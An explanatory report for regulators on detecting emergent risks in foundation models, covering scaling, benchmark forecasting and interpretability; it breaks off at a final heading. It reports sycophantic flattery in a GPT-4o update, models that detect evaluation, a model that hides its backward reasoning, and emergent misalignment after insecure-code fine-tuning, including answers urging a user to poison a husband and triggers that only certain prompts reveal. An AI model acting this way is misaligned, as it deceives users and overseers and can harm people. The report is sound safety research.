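# Detecting emergent risks in large foundation models: methods, cases and response times for regulators

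## What foundation models are and what a regulator is trying to detect

A foundation model is an AI model trained once on very large and varied data and then used for many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples, as are the leading image and video generators. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). The equivalent term in European Union law is "general-purpose AI model".

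Much safety regulation starts from a specification. For example, a brake manufacturer states the distance in which the brakes will stop a car, and an inspector checks it. No such specification exists for a foundation model's abilities, because its developers did not choose them one by one, and some of them surprise the developers. An emergent capability is one that smaller or earlier models lack, that larger or later models have, and that extrapolation from the earlier models did not predict. An emergent risk is a possible harm from an unplanned capability, an unplanned tendency in the model's behaviour, or use at a scale that testing did not cover. The regulator is trying to detect emergent risks, preferably before anyone comes to harm.

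### How a developer makes a foundation model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers text, images and computer code from across the internet, filters them, and trains a neural network to predict what comes next, such as the next word in a sentence. The network is in effect a collection of adjustable numbers called parameters, billions of them or more. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in this process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some laws use it as a rough marker of which models need closer scrutiny.

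The network learns arithmetic and French because they help it predict text, even though nobody sets it to learn either. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that people produced internet text while arguing, calculating and recalling facts, so a network that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at modelling the products of that thinking.

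Post-training then turns this raw predictor into something a customer can use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company first trains the model further on examples of ideal answers and then applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, among other things. The developer controls the signals and their relative weights, but only finds out later what behaviour they produce together.

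People have to test a model to find out what it can do, because nobody can yet read its abilities off its parameters. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, writing in 2024 about unforeseen large-scale harms from AI, points out that a model may be far more capable than anyone assumes, because people observe only the capabilities they test for.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic asked general language models to predict whether defendants in a Florida county would reoffend. The models had not been built for this task, and the researchers thought no language model should do it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score built for the purpose. When the prompt included the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending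 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, though the model made fewer such errors overall. Both accuracy and bias increased with model size, and neither would have been noticed if nobody had tested the models on this task.

Test results also depend on how the model is prompted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models improved sharply at adding large numbers once researchers prompted them to work step by step. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. If elicitation is weak, a model can pass a test and still show dangerous capabilities when a more determined user tries to draw them out. High scores can also overstate a model's ability because, as Kearns notes, it may have seen the test questions during training and memorised the answers.

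### Predictable averages, surprising abilities

A foundation model's loss, its average prediction error on text it has not seen, falls smoothly and predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters in the right proportions. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. The simplest form is $L = aC^{-b}$, where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the training compute, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the measurements. Multiplying the compute by ten therefore multiplies the loss by $10^{-b}$, whatever the model's initial size. The fit holds over several orders of magnitude, so a company can spend heavily on a larger model with some confidence that it will be better on average.

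Particular abilities need not improve as steadily as a model's average performance. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. They compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any given day. Addition is a tiny part of everything a language model predicts, so performance on it can change a great deal while the overall loss barely changes. Researchers still dispute how much of the suddenness is real and how much comes from the way they score the tests. A regulator who tracked only the loss of successive models would have seen a steady trend with no sign of the jump in arithmetic, and would miss a similar jump in a dangerous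 skill.

Concern about what this means for public institutions is about as old as the term "foundation model". In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, a short commentary on the 2021 Stanford paper, Jacob Steinhardt thought that the paper identified the right two themes but did not follow them through. The first was emergence, which Steinhardt took to mean a qualitative change that results from a quantitative one, as when ice warms by a degree and melts. The second was homogenisation, in which many products come to depend on a few models that then become slow and costly to replace. Together, these themes imply that new risks will arrive quickly in a world that has become hard to change.

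Steinhardt also roughly estimated that new capabilities took between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology. The first range rests on a handful of examples from the preceding few years, so it is more an informed guess than a measurement. In 2021, Steinhardt gave hacking as an example of a risky capability that might enable misuse "without sufficient time to respond".

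### Three sources of emergent risk

Hacking is also the clearest recent case of risk from a new capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could, on its own, find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers did not know about. Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge, so improvements that made the model more useful to programmers would also have made it more useful to criminals.

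A model can develop a new behavioural tendency without gaining a new capability. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The model could already flatter users before the update, but now it did so more readily. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, combined badly. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers and weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Someone who read a single warm reply from the new version would have had little reason to object to it.

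Ordinary use at enormous scale can also create risk, even if the model does not change. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. Many had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice, a use the company had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a main focus of its safety work. At that scale, a fault that hurts one weekly user in a million hurts 500 people a week, but a trial with 10,000 users would have only about a 1% chance of including anyone affected. A fault in a shared model can also affect many organisations, since a hospital, a bank and a school may all have bought products that run on it.

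The three often mix. Sycophancy in a chatbot with a few thousand users would have been a curiosity.

### Who can see what, and when

A model passes through several stages, and people outside the company can see different things at each. In the table below, "internal deployment" means the developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran on the model.

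| Stage | What the developer can observe | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Loss, the data, the reward signals, test results on successive snapshots | Almost nothing, unless the developer tells them |
| Internal deployment | Logs of staff use, monitoring alerts, colleagues' complaints | Very little; test results, if the developer grants early access |
| Release | All test results, including those for versions it never released | The system card and, for those with access, the model's answers |
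| Use | Usage patterns and feedback from its own customers | Harm to particular people and organisations |

Mythos Preview shows how the stages can unfold. According to Anthropic's system card, early signs during training suggested that the model had very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was worried enough to hold its first 24-hour internal review of whether a model might damage the company's own systems. An early version passed, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model publicly 42 days later, on 7 April. By then it had given the model to outside testers, including government organisations.

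The 24 hours were not enough to reveal the most concerning behaviours. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes Anthropic's admission, in its own documents, that these emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The public therefore could not observe the most informative stage, at least for this kind of behaviour.

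Government testers are a partial exception. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked hacking ability since 2023 with progressively harder tests. Its own evaluations of Mythos Preview confirmed a step up in ability, as the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to. Few other public bodies have their own record of past results to compare a new model against. But AISI depends on access that developers grant voluntarily.

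Even a developer can discover a problem too late to keep it out of its next model. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the habit emerged without any alarming test result, was harmless in a single answer, and became obvious only across model generations. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the company removed a faulty reward signal in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 kept the habit because its training had started before anyone found the cause. A harmful habit could persist into a new model in the same way.

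A regulator usually knows even less about a model than its developer does. Developers know what went into the training data, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting trade secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that building a comparable model for an independent check would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies also have internal models more capable than any the public can use. Models can often detect that they are being evaluated, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), so even with access, a regulator's tests may understate the harm the models could cause in the real world.

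The developer's advantage is smallest once a model is in wide use, when a doctor or a bank's fraud team may notice something that wouldn't appear in any usage log. But by then they are seeing the harm itself, or something close to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lead to a useless or even harmful rule, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime.

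### Four questions about a warning signal

A warning signal is a measurement that changes before the risk it is meant to predict. To judge whether a signal would have helped, a regulator needs to know what it was, who could see it, its lead time (the time between the signal and the arrival of the capability or harm), and how often it could be wrong.

Before OpenAI launched the sycophantic update, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Only people inside OpenAI could know this. There was time to act on the signal, but managers overrode it because automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. OpenAI gives no count of how often testers have the same feeling about updates that turn out fine, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

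The missing number is the false-alarm rate. A signal can miss a real danger or fire when there is none, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it fires. When real dangers are rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an agency screens 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous, with a test that catches all 10 and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. The test will also flag 19 of the 190 harmless models, so about two in three of its 29 alarms will be false, and each false alarm may delay a product for no reason.

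## Whether capabilities appear suddenly as models grow

If capabilities grow gradually as models get larger, tests on one model will show early signs of what the next, larger one can do. If they appear suddenly, tests will not detect a new capability until a model already has it. Researchers have debated since 2022 whether capabilities appear suddenly, and a recent overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still treats the question as contested.

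### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models gave no sign of. On a graph of test score against training compute, the score stays flat at the level of guessing, then climbs steeply. Wei, Tay and colleagues found dozens of such curves in published results for several families of language models.

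One curve covers arithmetic, including the three-digit sums on which GPT-3 improved abruptly. GPT-3's score began to rise from its lowest level at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, in the version with 13 billion parameters. The score of Google's LaMDA models began to rise at about $10^{23}$ FLOP and 68 billion parameters.

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla, at about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of training compute. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was to blame and proposed training a different kind of model. But more scale was enough, as Google's PaLM beat guessing without such a redesign once it reached $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and 540 billion parameters. The next smaller PaLM had used about an eighth of the compute, so the results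 don't show how abruptly performance improved between the two.

Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the scale at which abilities appear, and it did. LLaMA-13B, a later model from Meta, used less compute than the full GPT-3 and had under a tenth as many parameters, but it scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark.

### The objection that the test creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that a model with $N$ parameters gets each token right with probability $p$, and that its loss falls smoothly with size, as scaling laws predict. Then $p$ rises smoothly too:

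$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants, and $\alpha$ is negative. If the test gives credit only when all $L$ tokens of the answer are right, and errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is $p^L$. Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves. For a 10-token answer, it gives the following.

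| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

A plot of the last column shows an ability appearing from almost nothing, while the middle column, which comes from the same answers, shows steady progress.

A small test makes the effect worse. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the top row has about a 90% chance of scoring zero and appearing completely unable to do the task, even though it would get about ten questions right out of 10,000.

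Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. The model gets full credit if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other, and no credit otherwise. With four options, the probability of the right one could rise from 5% to 24% without earning any credit, and a small further increase could then earn full credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, relied on either exact matching or multiple-choice grading.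 In small image-recognition networks, they deliberately made abilities appear to emerge suddenly by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

This is strong evidence that the choice of score can create a jump, but weaker evidence that every jump arises this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not rule out real emergence. Some coverage went further, such as Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, which suggested that people could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable new abilities "to bed".

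Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved in small models even while their scores stayed near the minimum. But they could not use the loss to predict the scale at which the scores would start to rise sharply.

### Thresholds that survive a finer score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

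On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four were exam questions and mathematical word problems, each in both languages. On these, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss had fallen to about 2.2, after which its scores started to climb.

Du and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the threshold on the exam questions. They plotted the probability that the model gave to the right option, which can show small gains, and the threshold was still there. The Brier score, another continuous measure, did improve earlier. But it also depends on how the model spreads its probability over the wrong options, so it can improve without the model getting any closer to the right answer. Du and colleagues did not repeat the check on the word problems, where exact matching could still explain the jump.

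A developer could use a threshold like this because it knows its model's loss throughout training, but an outsider would struggle to. The figure of 2.2 is specific to one collection of text, one way of splitting it into tokens and one model design, so another company's losses would not be on the same scale. The threshold also can't be located until a model has crossed it. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and these scored close to chance on all four benchmarks.

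A flat average score can also hide changes in performance on easier and harder questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the 14,042 questions in MMLU by difficulty and compared the results of 56 models. As models grew, their performance on the hard questions fell and then rose, while their performance on the easy questions rose, fell and rose again. Among the smaller models, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average hardly changed. The average began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions began its second rise.

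One hard question, about the direction in which heat *doesn't* flow, shows how a model can get worse by learning something. The smaller models tended to overlook the negation and gave the right answer the lowest probability of the four options. A model that has learned a little physics but misses the "doesn't" will do worse on this question than one that guesses at random.

Wu and Lo turned this into a forecasting method. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, then averaged the two and converted the result into a predicted accuracy. On three benchmarks, this predicted the rise better than the usual S-shaped curve fitted to the overall score. But the test was easier than a real forecast, because they located each threshold by eye from the full data and chose the type of curve after seeing the shape of the trends. A regulator with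 data from only the smaller models would not know whether a threshold was near, or whether there was one at all.

### The same size of model can gain an ability or miss it

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, a claim of emergence is stronger if it still holds when researchers change the scoring method, separate easier questions from harder ones, and change the prompt, and if they can find a mechanism inside the model.

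Training starts from a network of random numbers, and a different random start gives a slightly different model. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a set of small language models built for research. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs per size, each with a different random start. In one task, the model sees a sequence begin to repeat and has to supply the next item.

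At the smaller sizes, some runs learned the task and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it. Runs of the same size learned it at different times, though larger models did so earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved snapshot and the next. The results were similar on three other tasks.

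The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on at each step. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the snapshot just after the jump into the one just before it, the earlier snapshot recovered most of the performance. The ability therefore had a specific internal cause, but finding it required access to the training run.

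Baherwani and colleagues built on *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which had found a similar split in somewhat larger models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues took two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, replaced part of the final layers with random numbers and trained the model further, 80 times for each mixture of training data. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs with 0.5 billion parameters fell into two groups. One group scored near zero on MMLU because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The runs with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or above. The two groups in the smaller model remained distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so scoring alone had not created them. However, much of what the successful runs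 had gained was the modest skill of answering in the right format.

Zhao and colleagues think both sides of the dispute are partly right. The chance that a training run produces an ability can rise smoothly with model size, even though any single run either produces it or doesn't. Developers normally train only one model at each size, so they see a jump at the size where a run first happens to succeed. When Zhao and colleagues trained tiny models on addition, a few runs succeeded at sizes well below those at which most did.

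*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes, on several continuous measures at once. All of this evidence comes from small models. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in the Qwen experiment. Training dozens of copies of a leading model would cost far too much, so nobody knows how much luck matters at that scale.

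If chance differences between training runs do affect which abilities a model gains, finding no dangerous ability in a smaller model gives only weak reassurance. For example, if 30% of runs at some size would gain a dangerous ability, a single test model would lack it 70% of the time, and three independently trained models would all lack it about a third of the time. The developer could truthfully report finding nothing, and its next model might still have the ability.

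### What a smooth measure is worth to a regulator

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every case, and a smooth measure lies behind each apparent jump, forecasters could see that measure start to move long before the headline score. But they would have to know beforehand which measure to track. This is easy for addition, because there is an answer key and anyone can count the wrong digits. An attack on a hospital's network has no answer key, so someone has to think of the attack, break it into stages and decide what counts as partial progress. Nobody can do this for an ability they haven't thought of, so that ability would go unmeasured.

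Limited access to models is another obstacle. Schaeffer and colleagues could re-examine GPT-3 because the public could send it questions, but they could not re-examine PaLM or Chinchilla, whose developers kept them private. Some of the finer scores also require the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, which a chat window doesn't show.

Even a regulator with the right measure could see risk rise suddenly, because harm mostly depends on whether a model can complete the whole task. If an attack has 50 steps and any failure ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 200 tries. At 99% it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. Smooth improvement in each step therefore takes the attack from almost always failing to almost always working. The jump is a statistical artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, but the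 damage, such as a hospital losing its computers, is real. In practice, a model can retry a failed step, or a skilled accomplice can repair it. This makes the curve less steep, and a half-working attack can still be useful to someone able to fix it.

A smooth measure can also raise false alarms. It rises for harmless and dangerous skills alike, so the regulator must choose a level at which to act, and none of these experiments offers one. Sudden jumps can be false alarms too. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 possible scores for each and about ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations, some of which will show a jump by chance.

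A regulator could therefore reasonably ask developers for partial-credit scores alongside pass rates, on tests large enough to distinguish a pass rate of zero from one in a thousand. This would take little extra work for a developer that already runs the tests. It would help with dangers that somebody has already thought to test for, but not with unforeseen ones.

### A forecast checked against events

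Performance on a benchmark is easier to forecast once models have begun to improve on it. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted how well AI agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks, would do on three benchmarks by early 2026. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven problems in machine-learning research, on which a score of 0 matches the agent's starting code and 1 matches a baseline set by human experts.

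Their method first predicts future ratings by extending a straight line through those of the best models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score. They chose this method after testing six on older data, fitting each to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. Its typical error was about 9.5 percentage points. One alternative did slightly better, but it needed test results that were not public for all the leading models. Fitting the S-shaped curve requires some models whose scores have already started to rise, so the method cannot predict progress on an ability where models still score no better than guessing.

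They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation because the difference was so large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own simple tools and 62% with the best public set-up. The outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which also gives the median predictions of 421 respondents to a survey about AI in 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, low elicitation | Forecast for January 2026, high elicitation | Survey median for end of 2025 | Best score at end of 2025 |
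|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast for software was about six points too high, which is within the method's usual error, but the one for hacking was 16 points too low. On RE-Bench, the best model attempted five of the seven tasks and was already above the expert baseline on those five, a level Pimpale and colleagues had expected models to reach around December 2026. They had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because the method did not account for the new reasoning models, which do much more computation before answering. They had also noted that METR, the research group behind the RE-Bench data, had put little effort into elicitation.

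The low forecast for software was probably wrong too. *AI in 2025*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74% on the benchmark in late 2025. It does not specify the set-up, but if it was simple, the forecast was 20 points too low.

Survey respondents were close on RE-Bench but made much the same errors as the statistical method on the other two benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests that many of them failed to extend the existing trend on Cybench, and that some expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Other forecasters expected too much. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%.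 AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The survey forecasts were too low on hacking and weapons-related knowledge, where a regulator would least want underestimates, but two misses are too few to establish a pattern.

Pimpale and colleagues also estimated that the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page of outside notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, lists scores of 80.8% for Opus 4.6 and 93.9% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the estimate was right to within a few weeks, although the last 13 points came in a single step between two models.

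For Cybench, they forecast December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. According to *Section 3*, from the same set of notes, it solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran, out of the benchmark's 40. It would have scored 87.5% even if it had failed the other five. An agency planning around the December date would have been about ten months late.

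## Why explaining one output does not reveal a risk in the whole model

Benchmark forecasts use only a model's test scores. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside the model, but many of their methods explain only why the model produced one particular output, which is a narrower task than finding a hidden danger.

### How researchers explain one output

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input. One well-known method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral input called the baseline and moves to the real input in small steps. At each step it measures how much the output would change if one part of the input changed slightly. It then averages these sensitivities and multiplies the average by the distance that part has moved:

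$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here $F$ is the output score, $x$ is the real input, $x'$ is the baseline, $i$ is the part of the input being evaluated, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The results for all the parts add up to the difference between the scores for the real input and the baseline.

Suppose a toy lending model multiplies income by years in the current job, so an applicant with 2 units of income and 3 years scores 6. Compared with a baseline applicant who has zero income and zero years, income and years get 3 points each. Compared with one who has the same income and zero years, all 6 points go to years. Both explanations are correct, but they use different baselines. For a language model, the inputs are the words of the prompt, and the score is usually the probability of a particular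 next word.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) notes that researchers widely consider such scores less rigorous than changing a model's internal values and observing the effect. Circuit tracing includes experiments of this kind and also covers the steps between input and output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used at Anthropic. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a second network to imitate the neurons' combined effect using "features", units that are mostly inactive and often match a recognisable concept. For one prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the final output. They then discard the weaker connections, which leaves a diagram called an attribution graph.

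*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

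Explanations of single outputs suit the common legal question of why a particular person got a particular decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an answer in some cases. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those that score creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system, such as a bank, must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

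Article 86 prescribes no technical method, though feature attribution could help the bank find out which facts about the applicant mattered. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right matters only where EU data protection law gives no right to an explanation. The main obligations for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

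### What a single explanation leaves out

Someone has to choose an output before it can be explained. The applicant who was refused a loan has such an output and a reason to ask about it, but a regulator looking for an emergent risk has neither. If an output has already done harm, explaining it comes too late to be a warning. If it hasn't, someone has to pick it out from the enormous number of answers that a popular model gives every day.

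Lindsey and colleagues gave their model a hard calculation along with a user's suggested result. The model wrote out what looked like independent working, but the attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggestion. However, the researchers had designed the prompt with a clear guess about what they would find, and they point out that an audit without such a guess would be harder. They also got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

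Explaining many outputs can still miss a risk. An attribution graph includes only the features that were active on one prompt, so a thousand graphs of ordinary answers would not show a mechanism that only an unusual prompt activates.

One could instead study the connections that hold across all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found that these are often harder to interpret than the graphs for single prompts, because unrelated connections interfere with one another. They still used them to understand how a small model adds small numbers.

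### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues reported an experiment that shows how far a model's behaviour can change outside the task being monitored. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a small, specialised dataset. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a programming request with code that contained a security flaw, and none labelled the code as insecure.

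The new model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised the Nazis, and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. About 20% of the answers were misaligned on a selection of questions, and 5.9% were on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

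The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) explains that the team chose the eight questions behind the 20% after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour, but had fixed the larger set of 48 beforehand.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparison models that the team also trained. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and it seemed to matter that the model was giving it to people who hadn't asked for it. The amount of data also mattered, since models that saw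 only 500 different examples showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers made the discovery by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. The fine-tuned model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. The researchers then asked it for a napalm recipe, and it refused. An inspector who stopped there would have passed the model, but it gave malicious answers when the team asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

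If an inspector had only seen the model write code, feature attribution would have shown which words in a request led to a flawed line, and circuit tracing might have shown some of the steps in between. Both explanations could have been accurate, but neither would have given the inspector a reason to ask the model about marriages.

Other researchers have since produced the effect in many ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 datasets that reportedly cause it, from a collection covering 19 subject areas. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports material gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time on 168 prompts about other subjects.

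This misalignment is not universal, however. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. The misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent this without losing more of the new skill. But the test questions about harm and safety overlapped with the medical training, so some of that result is less surprising.

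Early stopping also depends on a test that can detect the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen if bad examples slipped into a developer's data. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when they added an instruction to format each answer as Python code. With the same instruction, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time.

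In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. A message about being bored on a road trip produced no misaligned answers, but one about being bored on a *fishing* trip produced them 8.7% of the time. One of Betley's comparison datasets, which contained insecure code for legitimate purposes, had looked harmless. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained the newer GPT-4.1 on it, 7.1% of the model's answers were misaligned if the question came with a similar educational framing.

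A test can therefore miss the problem just as an explanation can, if nobody thinks to mention fish.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

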